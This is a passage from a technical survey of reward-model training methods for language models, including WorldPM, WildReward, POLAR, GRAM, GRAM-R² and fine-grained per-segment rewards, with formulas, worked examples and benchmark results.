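| Wrong or off-topic answers, OffsetBias | 83.14 → 89.76 | 87.29 → 88.05 | 87.89 → 87.47 |
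| Harmlessness, RMB | 69.42 → 70.34 | 69.57 → 68.43 | 60.47 → 59.96 |
| Average change over all 18 tests | +3.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 |

WorldPM helped on 17 of the 18 tests with 7,000 pairs, but with 800,000 it helped on 11 and hurt on 7. This decline matches what Anthropic found with much smaller datasets, though it isn't purely an effect of size, because the datasets also differ in content and in who labeled them. The 7B model's average gain shrank less, from 2.6 points with 7,000 pairs to 1.3 with 800,000.

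WorldPM can greatly reduce the number of labels needed for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, the 72B WorldPM beat the ordinary 72B model fine-tuned on 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs on all eight objective tests. It lost to the ordinary model fine-tuned on 800,000 pairs on seven of the eight. WorldPM therefore looks valuable for a developer with a few thousand good labels, but at 72 billion parameters it would probably add little for one with close to a million.

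Some of the benefit comes from a weaker preference for style. For the 7B model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2, WorldPM raised accuracy on OffsetBias by 18.6 points without the style correction and by 7.7 with it. The uncorrected gain may better reflect practical use, since a reward model gets no such correction when it scores a policy's answers.

### Training a policy with WorldPM

The team also tested whether a better reward model produces a better policy. It fine-tuned two 72B reward models on Alibaba's own preference data, one starting from WorldPM and the other from an ordinary model. It then used each to train the reasoning model QwQ-32B with GRPO.

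On Alibaba's internal tests, WorldPM raised the policy's score from 56.63 to 64.51 in coding, from 61.19 to 66.22 in following instructions and from 73.52 to 78.07 in creative writing. The gains were smaller in mathematics (60.06 to 62.37) and open-ended questions (70.32 to 71.42). The paper's abstract reports gains of 4% to 8%, which fits only coding, following instructions and creative writing.

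Nobody outside Alibaba can check these results, because neither the preference data nor the tests are public. The gains were smaller on public tests, which also had little room for improvement. Scores rose from 91.06 to 93.13 on Arena Hard, from 90.90 to 91.04 on AlpacaEval, and from 8.56 to 8.62 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues give a single score for each policy with no error bars, so the smallest differences could easily be chance.

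### WildReward: learning from what users say next

Forum votes mostly rate answers that people wrote for other people. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, February 2026) uses what users write after a chatbot answers them, which is closer to a chatbot's actual work. The data come from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. If a user replies "I asked for Python, not C++", that reply is evidence that the previous answer didn't match the request.

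Most replies contain no such evidence. In a sample of 10,000, about 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. People complain when something goes wrong, but otherwise usually move on to the next question. The researchers had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, sort each reply into one of five categories: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. They told it to choose neutral unless there was strong evidence for another category.

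They then relabeled a neutral message as positive if it was close in meaning to a positive one at most two turns away, which added about 12,310 positive examples. They also corrected 572 cases in which the chatbot had rightly refused a harmful request and the user had complained. After dropping the remaining neutral cases, they had about 186,000 labeled answers.

There are no preference pairs in this data. Each answer has its own label y, from 1 for rejection to 4 for clear satisfaction. The reward model learns to estimate three probabilities, that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is

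R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7, which is also the expected value of the label. This training, called ordinal regression, uses the order of the categories without assuming that they are evenly spaced. It also puts answers to different prompts on the same scale, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't do. On 948 held-out WildChat answers, the WildReward models had a clearly higher AUROC than reward models trained on pairs. That test favors WildReward, though, because it comes from the same conversations as the training data and mostly the same labeling process.

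The 8-billion-parameter WildReward scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. It scored lower than the best conventional model on both RewardBench (86.0% against 95.1%) and Chatbot Arena choices (62.5% against 64.6%). Peng and colleagues think style misleads it less because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. They also found that, for the same amount of data, conversations from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

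The 572 corrected refusals were only about 0.3% of the data, but they had a large effect. When a 4B version was trained without the corrections, its accuracy at preferring refusals for harmful requests fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring helpful answers for harmless requests rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The corrections therefore made the model much more likely to reward refusals, including some unnecessary ones.

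The researchers also used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama generated eight answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst. The researchers trained Llama on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which doesn't need a separate reinforcement-learning stage. Llama's average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a conventional open reward model, was used instead.

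Forum voters can compare several answers to the same question, and an answer's score combines many opinions. A user's reaction to a chatbot's answer comes from one person, who knows what they wanted but usually sees only one answer. An advantage of reactions is that they concern chatbot answers, which the reward model will later have to score.

Both signals also leave out the people who didn't respond. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for signals such as copying an answer. Suppose 60 of 100 answers satisfy their users, but only 6 of those users copy the answer. If a developer counts the 94 uncopied answers as bad, 54 of the labels are wrong. The rate of copying also varies by task, since people often copy facts but rarely small talk. WildReward avoids part of this problem by dropping neutral replies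 instead of counting them as negative, but it still learns only from users who reacted.

Earlier results with such reactions were mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that learning from the content of users' feedback helped on short questions written for a benchmark but not on longer, more complex ones. WildReward's better results may come from its careful filtering, or from labels that reflect the opinion of a capable language model, gpt-oss-120b, instead of the user's. When a user's reply was unclear, the labeling instructions allowed the model to judge the answer itself and mark it as positive or negative. Peng and colleagues don't report how many labels were produced this way, or how well a reward model would do if gpt-oss-120b labeled the same answers without seeing the users' replies.

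## POLAR and GRAM: pretraining without preference labels

Forum votes and users' complaints are easy to collect, but they still record somebody's judgment of an answer. In 2025, two research groups in China tried pretraining reward models on answers without using anyone's judgment of them. In June, Wang, Gan and colleagues trained a model to write pairs of answers before it learned to choose between them (*GRAM*, 2025). In July, Dou, Liu and colleagues trained a model to recognize when the same language model had written two answers (*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, 2025). They called this policy discriminative learning, or POLAR.

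Neither task requires knowing which answer is better, so developers can generate as much training data as they can afford. But for the same reason, neither task teaches a model to score good answers above bad ones, so developers have to add human judgment elsewhere.

### From a reward to a target policy

POLAR starts from the objective that reinforcement learning already uses, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. For any given reward r, one policy does best on this objective, and it has a known formula:

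π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the starting policy's probability for each answer y and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two policies:

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

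The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer scores higher. The rest is a log density ratio, which measures how much more likely the target policy π\* is to write the answer than the starting policy. Suppose β is 0.1 and the target policy writes an answer with probability 0.06, while the starting policy writes it with probability 0.02. That answer scores 0.1 × log 3, or about 0.11, more than an answer both policies are equally likely to write.

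So a developer could define a reward by choosing a policy to imitate, without listing the qualities of a good answer. This is mathematically exact but not directly useful, because computing the ratio requires the target policy's probabilities, and a developer who had those would already have the policy that training is supposed to produce.

Dou and colleagues then average the reward over the target policy's answers. Apart from the constant, this gives β times the KL divergence between the target and the starting policy. On this basis, they build a reward model that estimates how far the current policy is from the target and gives higher rewards as the distance shrinks.

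From this step on, the argument is heuristic. The average in the derivation grows as the two policies move apart, while POLAR's reward should fall. The divergence also describes whole distributions, but a reward model scores single answers, so it has to estimate whether two policies behave alike from one answer by each. The idea is still reasonable, because a policy that behaved exactly like a good target would be just as good. But the equations don't show that scoring imperfect answers by their resemblance to a target's answer ranks them correctly.

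### Matching answers to their authors

A POLAR reward model reads a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returns a score for the candidate. For each pretraining example, one policy writes two answers, A₁ and A₂, and a different policy writes a third, B₁. A₁ serves as the reference, and the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B₁))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with "same author" in place of "preferred".

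Suppose the prompt asks how many days there were in 2024. A small model writes "2024 had 365 days" and then, on a second try, "There were 365 days". A larger model correctly writes "366, because it was a leap year". The small model's first answer is the reference, and the reward model scores its second answer at −1.0 and the larger model's answer at −2.5. The difference is 1.5, so the reward model gives the small model's second answer a probability of about 0.82 of being the match, and the loss is 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70, and training would push up the score of the small model's wrong answer because it matches the reference.

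With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the ideal score under this loss is

r(x, A₁, y) = log [p(y | same author as A₁) / p(y | different author)] + a constant

This is also a log density ratio, but it differs from the one in the derivation. The numerator estimates the density under whichever policy probably wrote the reference, and the denominator averages over other policies in the training pool instead of using the starting policy. A model can therefore learn anything that distinguishes one language model's writing from another's, including vocabulary, formatting, knowledge and typical mistakes. It can't learn which of these are desirable, because the researchers picked both policies at random and a weak model was as likely to supply the reference as a strong one.

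The 184 policies in the pool were 53 open base models, which had only learned to predict text, 53 open chat models, and 78 checkpoints saved while training another base model. Most prompts were opening passages, up to 1,024 tokens long, from ordinary pretraining documents, and the policies continued them for up to 4,096 tokens. The full corpus contained 3.6 trillion tokens, and chat models wrote only about 1% of it. When a policy got stuck repeating itself, the researchers shortened the repetition but kept enough to show the tendency, which also helps identify the policy.

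The two POLAR reward models have 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters and were trained starting from InternLM2.5 language models. Training the larger one took 175 hours on 912 GPUs, or about 160,000 GPU-hours. The data needed no preference labels, but generating it took further computation.

### Where people come in

After pretraining, Dou and colleagues fine-tuned POLAR on about 150,000 prompts, each with three answers that company staff had ranked from best to worst. The best answer became the reference, and the model learned to score the second-best above the worst, using the same loss as before. From these rankings, the model learns which differences from the reference matter to people.

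To keep the link with policies, the researchers treat the three answers as if they came from three policies of different quality. In the method as they describe it, a single policy generates all three. But in the data, most prompts came from public preference datasets that already had two answers, and the researchers added a third from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3. The ranking may therefore still contain information about which model wrote each answer.

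Using the reward model also requires choosing a reference each time. For reinforcement learning, the team collected 1.25 million prompts and had one of the same four models write a reference for each. No person checked these answers, so in practice the four models' answers set the standard for the policy.

One of the paper's examples shows what this kind of reward favors. The prompt asks how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference is one sentence giving the correct number, three. POLAR-7B gave these scores:

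| Candidate answer | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Same sentence as the reference | 0.69 |
| Correct, one sentence, different wording | −1.34 |
| Correct, after spelling out the word and counting | −6.48 |
| Correct number, after a wrong count | −9.29 |
| Wrong, one sentence | −9.52 |

The model scored every fully correct answer above the wrong one and detected the faulty reasoning in the fourth. But it also scored a correct answer five points lower because it showed steps that the reference did not. A policy trained on these scores would learn the reference's style along with its content.

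### How much the reference answer explains

The paper's main accuracy claims come from the RMB tests, supplemented with the team's own questions. The best-ranked answer to each question served as the reference, and the reward model had to score the second-ranked answer above the third. Dou and colleagues report that POLAR-7B reached 81.0% accuracy on STEM questions, compared with 54.8% for the strongest existing reward models, and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 57.9%. On average, it beat WorldPM-72B by 5.8 points with about a tenth of the parameters.

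Knowing the best answer helps a lot in ranking the other two, so to keep the comparison fair, the researchers scored the existing models both with and without the reference and reported the better result. To include the reference, they put it in the prompt as a "desired output" and had the reward model score the candidate as a reply to that prompt. The existing models had never trained on prompts like this, and the two whose results the paper gives in full did slightly worse on average with the reference.

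Even so, some existing models scored higher on STEM than the paper's figure of 54.8%. InternLM2-Reward-20B got 60.7% when given the reference, and a general-purpose OpenAI embedding model got 72.9% just by measuring how similar each answer was to the reference.

The ablation is more informative, because it holds the fine-tuning data fixed. The team fine-tuned a 7B model on the same rankings without POLAR pretraining, once with the reference answers and once as an ordinary reward model without them. These are the accuracies in percent:

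| 7B reward model | STEM | Creative writing | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pretraining, no reference | 54.8 | 65.8 | 70.8 |
| No pretraining, with reference | 77.4 | 86.8 | 76.5 |
| POLAR | 81.0 | 85.5 | 76.3 |

Almost all of the improvement came from giving the model a reference and teaching it to use one. Pretraining raised the STEM score by 3.6 points, lowered the creative writing score by 1.3 and made no real difference overall. The STEM percentages in the table are consistent with a set of 84 questions, in which case the 3.6-point gain would be three questions. Pretraining can't explain the lead over WorldPM-72B, since the model without pretraining did just as well. Pretraining helped the 1.8B model a little more, raising its average from 72.6% to 74.0%.

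The researchers also tested the 1.8B model after pretraining but before any training on human rankings, which is a fair measure of what author matching teaches by itself. The model chose the better answer 66.3% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the embedding model. Nearly a trillion tokens of author matching therefore gave it little advantage here over an off-the-shelf measure of similarity. A model that has learned nothing about quality can still do better than chance when it has an excellent answer to compare with, because better answers tend to look more like the excellent one.

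Dou and colleagues also contrast POLAR's 150,000 labeled examples with about 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B, an open reward model. But elsewhere in the POLAR paper they say that Skywork-Reward-8B was trained on 80,000 preference pairs, which is fewer than POLAR used. WorldPM's 15 million pairs came from forum votes, so nobody had to label them for training. POLAR may well need fewer labels than some reward models, but these comparisons don't establish that.

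### Training policies with POLAR

Pretraining looks more useful when POLAR trains a policy. The team used PPO to train four chat models with each reward model and tested them on 20 benchmarks. Average scores were:

| Policy | Before training | With WorldPM-72B | With POLAR-1.8B | With POLAR-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.36 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
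| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

POLAR again used reference answers. The researchers tried giving them to the other reward models too, but the resulting policies were consistently better without them. To separate the effect of references from that of pretraining, the team repeated the ablation with InternLM3-8B as the policy. An ordinary 7B reward model raised the policy's average from 56.49 to 59.73, adding references raised it to 60.76, and adding pretraining raised it to 63.18. Pretraining therefore contributed 2.4 of the 6.7 points, more than twice as much as the references. For the 1.8B reward model, it contributed 3.2 of the 6.1 points.

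Pretraining the 7B model added 6.2 points on open-ended chat and 5.0 on following instructions, but only 0.4 to 1.4 on coding, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge.

Dou and colleagues think preference tests miss much of what makes a reward model useful, which could explain why pretraining helps here but not on those tests. Another possible explanation is that a policy's answers change during training, so the reward model has to score kinds of text that weren't in its fine-tuning data, and a model pretrained on the output of 184 policies is less likely to misjudge them. The paper doesn't test this directly. The ablation also compares POLAR pretraining with no extra training, rather than with the same amount of ordinary language modeling. The language modeling comparison would have been a useful control, since pretraining nearly doubled the amount of text the 7B model had been trained on.

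The gains varied widely between benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B gained 9.0 points on average, and 5.3 of these came from three of the 20 benchmarks: AlpacaEval, Arena Hard and WildBench. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 23.7 to 72.3. The same three benchmarks account for 3.7 of the 6.0 points that Qwen2.5-32B gained. An AI model judges the answers on all three, so a policy that has learned to write like GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 could gain partly through style. Llama's rise from 29.8 to 39.9 on GPQA is harder to attribute to style, because GPQA's science questions have known answers. Llama's score on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, fell from 60.7 to 50.7.

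Imitating these strong reference answers directly worked less well than training with the reward model. When the team fine-tuned three of the policies this way, InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B ended up slightly worse than before, and Qwen2.5-32B gained only 1.3 points. Unlike imitation, the reward model gives the policy information about its own attempts.

Dou and colleagues also measured how pretraining improves with scale, using five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters. The loss L on held-out triples fitted

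L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425) and L = 2.4 · C^(−0.0342)

where N is the number of parameters and C the amount of computation. Both fits are close, with R² values of about 0.99, but the improvement is slow. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 3%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 9%. The loss also measures how well the model matches answers to authors, so the fit doesn't tell us how fast the reward model gets better at training policies. On that question there are only the two POLAR models to compare, and the larger one's advantage ranged from 0.6 points with InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to 3.6 with Llama.

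POLAR's main practical limitation is that it needs a reference. A developer has to write or generate a good answer to every training prompt, which is hardest for the tasks that current models do badly. The researchers say that in early trials, a correct answer to a different problem that required similar reasoning sometimes worked as a reference, but they haven't tested this systematically.

### GRAM: learning to write both answers

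GRAM also scores an answer by comparing it with another, but it rewards the answer for being better than the other one, not for resembling it. It is a generative reward model, which means it keeps the language model's usual last layer and outputs its judgement as text. It takes an instruction, a prompt and two answers, then outputs the token A or B for the better one. To turn this into a reward for a single answer, Wang and colleagues compare the answer with a second one in both orders and average the probabilities that it is better. If those are 0.8 when it comes first and 0.7 when it comes second, the reward is 0.75. Using both orders reduces the effect of any bias towards the first or second position. In reinforcement learning, the second answer is the one the policy produces by always choosing its most likely next token, so GRAM doesn't need a stronger model to supply references.

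The model first trains on prompts with two answers each and no labels, learning to write both answers in sequence. The loss is

loss = −log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x, y₁)

The first term is ordinary training on how to answer a prompt. The second trains the model to produce another answer given the prompt and the first answer, so the model can benefit from learning how answers to the same prompt resemble each other and differ. Wang and colleagues argue that this teaches features useful for comparison, since in any pair one answer is better or the two are about equal. The loss doesn't guarantee this, because the model may be able to predict most of the second answer from the prompt alone.

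Their ablation gives the argument some support. Skipping this stage lowered RewardBench accuracy by 3.9 points, and training on only the first answer of each pair lowered it by 1.9. So about half of the benefit comes from learning to write answers, and the rest comes from learning to write the second answer given the first.

Labels enter in a second stage, where the model reads both answers and learns to output the right letter. Wang and colleagues found that label smoothing helped here. Instead of training the model to put all of its probability on the labeled answer, they gave the other one a small share ε, which they set to 0.1. If A is the labeled answer, the loss becomes

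loss = −(1 − ε) log P(A) − ε log P(B)

Let d be the difference between the raw scores that the model gives to the two letters before turning them into probabilities. Then P(A) is σ(d), and the loss simplifies to

loss = −log σ(d) + εd

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second is a penalty for overconfidence. Without the penalty, the model can always lower its loss by making d larger. With ε at 0.1, the loss is lowest when d is about 2.2 and P(A) is 0.9. The two terms are then 0.11 and 0.22, for a total of 0.33. If d grows to 5, the first term falls to nearly zero, but the penalty rises to 0.5. Penalizing confidence makes sense for preference data, where people often disagree and certainty is rarely justified. For a 3B model, smoothing raised RewardBench accuracy from 82.1% to 83.6%.

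As the researchers point out, the formula shows that GRAM and ordinary reward models share a training loss. However, an ordinary reward model scores each answer separately, so its scores always produce a consistent ranking. GRAM computes d from both answers together, so it could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a public collection of preference data. The table gives accuracies in percent. The first test set also comes from Unified-Feedback, and the last consists of Anthropic comparisons on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

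| 8B reward model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | Anthropic's comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, with a reward head | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Generative, with label smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 | 79.5 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

GRAM beat the ordinary reward model by 11 points on RewardBench, but over half of that came from switching to a generative model. Pretraining accounts for roughly another 4 points. Pretraining also seems to have made GRAM more reliable as a training signal. In PPO experiments, Wang and colleagues tracked the quality of the policy's responses with a separate reward model trained on preferences for similar prompts. The other reward models soon led to overoptimization, but with GRAM the separate model's scores rose along with the reward. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the policy's win rate was 3.1% before PPO,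 5.8% after PPO with the plain generative model, and 11.1% after PPO with GRAM.

GRAM's benefits depend a good deal on what the unlabeled answers are about. In one experiment the team fine-tuned models on 5,000 labeled summaries after different kinds of pretraining:

| Pretraining data | Accuracy on summaries |
| --- | --- |
| None | 56.5% |
| 100,000 general pairs, summaries removed | 67.4% |
| 100,000 general pairs, including summaries | 71.6% |
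| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

Even training on unrelated answers helped a lot, but training on unlabeled summaries added about 7 more points. This is useful for a developer who has plenty of text from a specialized field but few people qualified to judge it. In another test, a fully trained GRAM model reached 75.6% with only 3,000 labeled summaries, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000.

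The researchers made the unlabeled data by dropping the labels from preference datasets, so it still reflects somebody's choice of which answers were worth comparing. Meta had also used human feedback to train the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so it probably contained a good deal of information about people's preferences before GRAM's first stage began. Wang and colleagues report that a version of GRAM trained without preference labels performed comparably to the full one when they forced it to answer A or B. That ability may have come partly from Meta's training, and not only from learning to write pairs of answers.

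### GRAM-R²: adding written reasons

GRAM outputs a letter and POLAR outputs a number, both without explanation. In *GRAM-R²*, released in September 2025, much of the group behind GRAM trained a reward model to compare two answers in writing before choosing one. Few preference datasets include reasons, so Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) used self-training, in which a model labels new data and then learns from its own labels.

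They began with HelpSteer3, a set of about 40,500 comparisons in which people had also written comments on the answers. They used it to train a separate "preference-proving" model, based on Qwen3-14B. This model takes a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one, and explains why that answer is better. This is easier than judging the answers, because the label already gives the verdict.

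The preference-proving model then wrote explanations for a million labeled comparisons that had none. It drafted four for each comparison, and the researchers kept the one with the highest value of

score = −log p(explanation | prompt, answers, label) / log p(explanation)

Suppose one draft has a log-probability of −50 given the comparison and −100 without it, which gives a score of −0.5. A vaguer draft, such as one that praises the answer as clear and helpful, might have −80 and −90, which gives −0.89. The first draft scores higher because it fits this comparison much better than it would fit a random one.

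After learning from these million examples, GRAM-R² went through three rounds of self-training on answers from Stack Exchange, without the votes:

1. GRAM-R² judged 750,000 new pairs, several times each, and the majority verdict became the label.
2. The researchers discarded badly formed outputs and kept the 500,000 pairs on which the model was most confident.
3. The preference-proving model wrote an explanation for each label.
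4. GRAM-R² trained again on the old and new examples together.

GRAM-R²'s training ended with fine-tuning on the human comments in HelpSteer3. The researchers compared the 8B version with an ordinary reward model and a plain generative one, both trained on the same million labels. On RM-Bench, GRAM-R² scored 85.7%, the ordinary model 76.0% and the generative one 79.2%. On JudgeBench, which tests judges on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, GRAM-R² scored 81.0%, the ordinary model 74.4% and the generative one 76.9%. The comparison slightly favors GRAM-R², because the other two didn't learn from HelpSteer3.

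Most of the gain seems to come from the written reasoning. Self-training with labels but no explanations gave 80.4% accuracy on RM-Bench, barely above the plain generative model. When GRAM-R² wrote its own explanations during self-training, it reached 84.1%, and using the separate preference-proving model added another 1.6 points. A version without the million labeled comparisons still reached 82.6%, though it kept the human comments from HelpSteer3.

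The explanations also work better when they come from a model trained to write them. In a smaller test with 100,000 examples, explanations from the trained Qwen3-14B led to 74.3% accuracy on RM-Bench, compared with 64.7% for explanations from GPT-4o, which the researchers only prompted. As a reward for PPO, GRAM-R² raised the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval to 13.8%, compared with 11.0% for a version of GRAM built on Qwen3-8B.

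Wang and colleagues didn't test POLAR because the benchmarks don't supply the reference answers it needs, so their work doesn't show which approach is better. The published gains aren't comparable either, because POLAR received the best answer in advance in its own tests.

In self-training, the new labels are only as good as the model that makes them. The model applies preferences learned from labeled data to new questions. This can make its judgments more consistent and its explanations better, but there is no outside check on whether those preferences are right. The explanations can't serve as a check because the preference-proving model generates a justification for whatever label it receives. If the label is wrong, GRAM-R² learns from a persuasive case for the worse answer. The filtering results show that this does harm. Keeping 700,000 pairs per round instead of 500,000 lowered accuracy,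 apparently because the extra pairs were those where the model had the lowest confidence and was most often wrong.

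## Fine-grained feedback: separate rewards for parts of an answer

Pretraining can make a reward model's scores more accurate, but a single score per answer still doesn't show which part of the answer earned it. Two research teams asked people to point to the errors directly. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark the faulty parts of answers to factual questions and trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had people check mathematical solutions one step at a time.

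### Marking errors in an answer

Wu and colleagues took their questions from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions that need an answer of several sentences. Each question came with Wikipedia passages that contained the relevant facts. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, T5-large, on 1,000 human-written answers, had it answer the remaining questions, and asked annotators to look for three kinds of error:

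| Kind of error | Text that the reward model scores | Agreement between two annotators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, up to a comma or semicolon | 83% |
| False or unverifiable facts | One sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | The whole answer | 85% |

Annotators highlighted each faulty span of words and labeled it with one kind of error. They didn't check whether spans they had marked as irrelevant were true. They also marked sentences in the passage that contained information missing from the answer, and rewrote the answer to fix every problem they had found. Two annotators rarely highlighted exactly the same words, but they usually agreed on whether a clause or sentence contained an error, so the researchers had the reward models score clauses and sentences instead of exact spans.

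The same workers took about six minutes to mark one answer and about six minutes to give ordinary preference labels for all six pairs among four answers to a question. Both kinds of feedback therefore cost about $1.65 per question. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes. Since a single comparison took only about a minute, marking is the better use of time only if a model learns more from one marked answer than from six comparisons. The six minutes don't include the time researchers spent reviewing about 70 qualification tests to find 15 good annotators.

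The first two reward models classify each clause or sentence of the answer, returning +1 if they detect no error and −1 if they detect one. The third scores the whole answer and is trained on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry loss. To make these pairs, the researchers used the annotators' corrected answers to identify the passage sentences a complete answer should draw on, then compared sampled answers by how well they covered those sentences.

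On held-out answers, the relevance model classified 69.6% of clauses correctly and the fact model 77.8% of sentences. The completeness model ordered 70.9% of pairs correctly. An ordinary reward model trained on the preference labels reached only 57.2% accuracy, not far above chance. People apparently find it hard to weigh a false sentence against a missing fact, so their labels are hard to predict.

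### From marked errors to a reward for each token

During PPO training, the policy receives this reward at token t:

rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1(t = Tₖⱼ) · wₖ · Rₖ(x, y, j) − β log [π(yₜ | sₜ) / π₀(yₜ | sₜ)]

Here k runs over the three reward models and j over the segments that model k scores. Tₖⱼ is the position of the last token in segment j, and the factor 1(t = Tₖⱼ) is one at that token and zero elsewhere. The weight wₖ multiplies each model's reward Rₖ and was 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the usual KL penalty for token t, where sₜ is the prompt and the answer so far.

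Suppose someone asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, how tall it is and how long it was the world's tallest structure. The policy answers: "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. It is 330 meters tall, and painters recoat it about every seven years. It remained the world's tallest structure until 1950." The clause about painters is irrelevant, and the last sentence is false because the Chrysler Building overtook the tower in 1930. Assume that the reward models catch both errors, that the completeness model gives 0.4, and that an ordinary reward model would give the whole answer 0.3. Leaving out the KL penalty, the rewards are:

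| Last token of | Rewards by segment | Sum | Whole-answer reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "… opened in 1889." | Relevant +0.3, true +0.5 | +0.8 | 0 |
| "It is 330 meters tall," | Relevant +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| "and painters … seven years." | Irrelevant −0.3, sentence true +0.5 | +0.2 | 0 |
| "… until 1950." | Relevant +0.3, false −0.5, completeness +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.3 |

PPO then computes an advantage for each token by comparing the rewards from that token onwards with the prediction of a second network, the value model. Earlier rewards don't count, so the tokens in the last sentence aren't penalized for the painters. Later rewards count for less the further ahead they are. With the setting that worked best for the segment rewards, a difference between reward and prediction adds about 36% of its size to the advantage of the token twenty places earlier, and 5% to that of the token sixty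 places earlier. The penalty for the false date therefore falls mainly on the sentence that contains it.

With a whole-answer reward, the 0.3 at the end has to serve as the signal for every token. The value model can still help by learning to predict a lower score once the false sentence appears, but it needs many scored answers to learn this. The best setting for the preference reward also spread the signal over more tokens, so that a difference sixty tokens ahead still counted for 55% of its full weight.

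### Tests on toxic text and long answers

The experiment on toxic language is the cleaner test of whether more frequent rewards help. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue 100,000 web prompts known to provoke offensive text. They calculated rewards using Perspective, a public classifier that rates text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). One policy received a single reward, equal to 1 minus the toxicity score of its complete text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity score before that sentence was added minus its score afterward.

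If the toxicity is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.5 after the second and 0.45 after the third, the sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.4 and +0.05. They add up to −0.45, while the whole-text reward is 0.55. The difference is always 1, as long as an empty text has a toxicity of 0. Both policies were therefore trained toward the same goal, and only the timing of the reward differed.

| Policy | Toxicity of the worst of four samples | Perplexity |
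| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, untrained | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| Whole-text reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a larger language model, and lower values suggest more fluent writing. GeDi and DExperts steer the model while it writes instead of training it with rewards. The policy trained with sentence rewards was the least toxic, stayed nearly as fluent as the original, and learned faster. The researchers tuned the two trained policies separately, and the one with sentence rewards had a weaker KL penalty (0.1 against 0.3), which alone tends to lower toxicity. A weaker penalty also tends to make text less fluent, but that did not happen here. The same classifier supplied the rewards and the test scores, so some of the improvement may come from exploiting the classifier's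 errors.

For the long answers, the researchers compared the fine-grained method with the starting model, a model fine-tuned on all the human-written answers, and a policy trained with the ordinary preference reward. The table shows automatic scores on 948 test questions.

| Model | Clauses without irrelevance or repetition | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
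| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| Fine-tuned on all human answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.04 |
| Preference reward | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| Fine-grained rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

These scores come from the three reward models that trained the fine-grained policy, so the comparison favors that policy. Human annotators found the same pattern in 200 of the answers. The fine-grained policy made fewer factual errors than the other models, while the preference-trained policy wrote more irrelevant or repetitive text than the starting model. Annotators judged the fine-grained policy's answers more complete than the preference-trained policy's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%.

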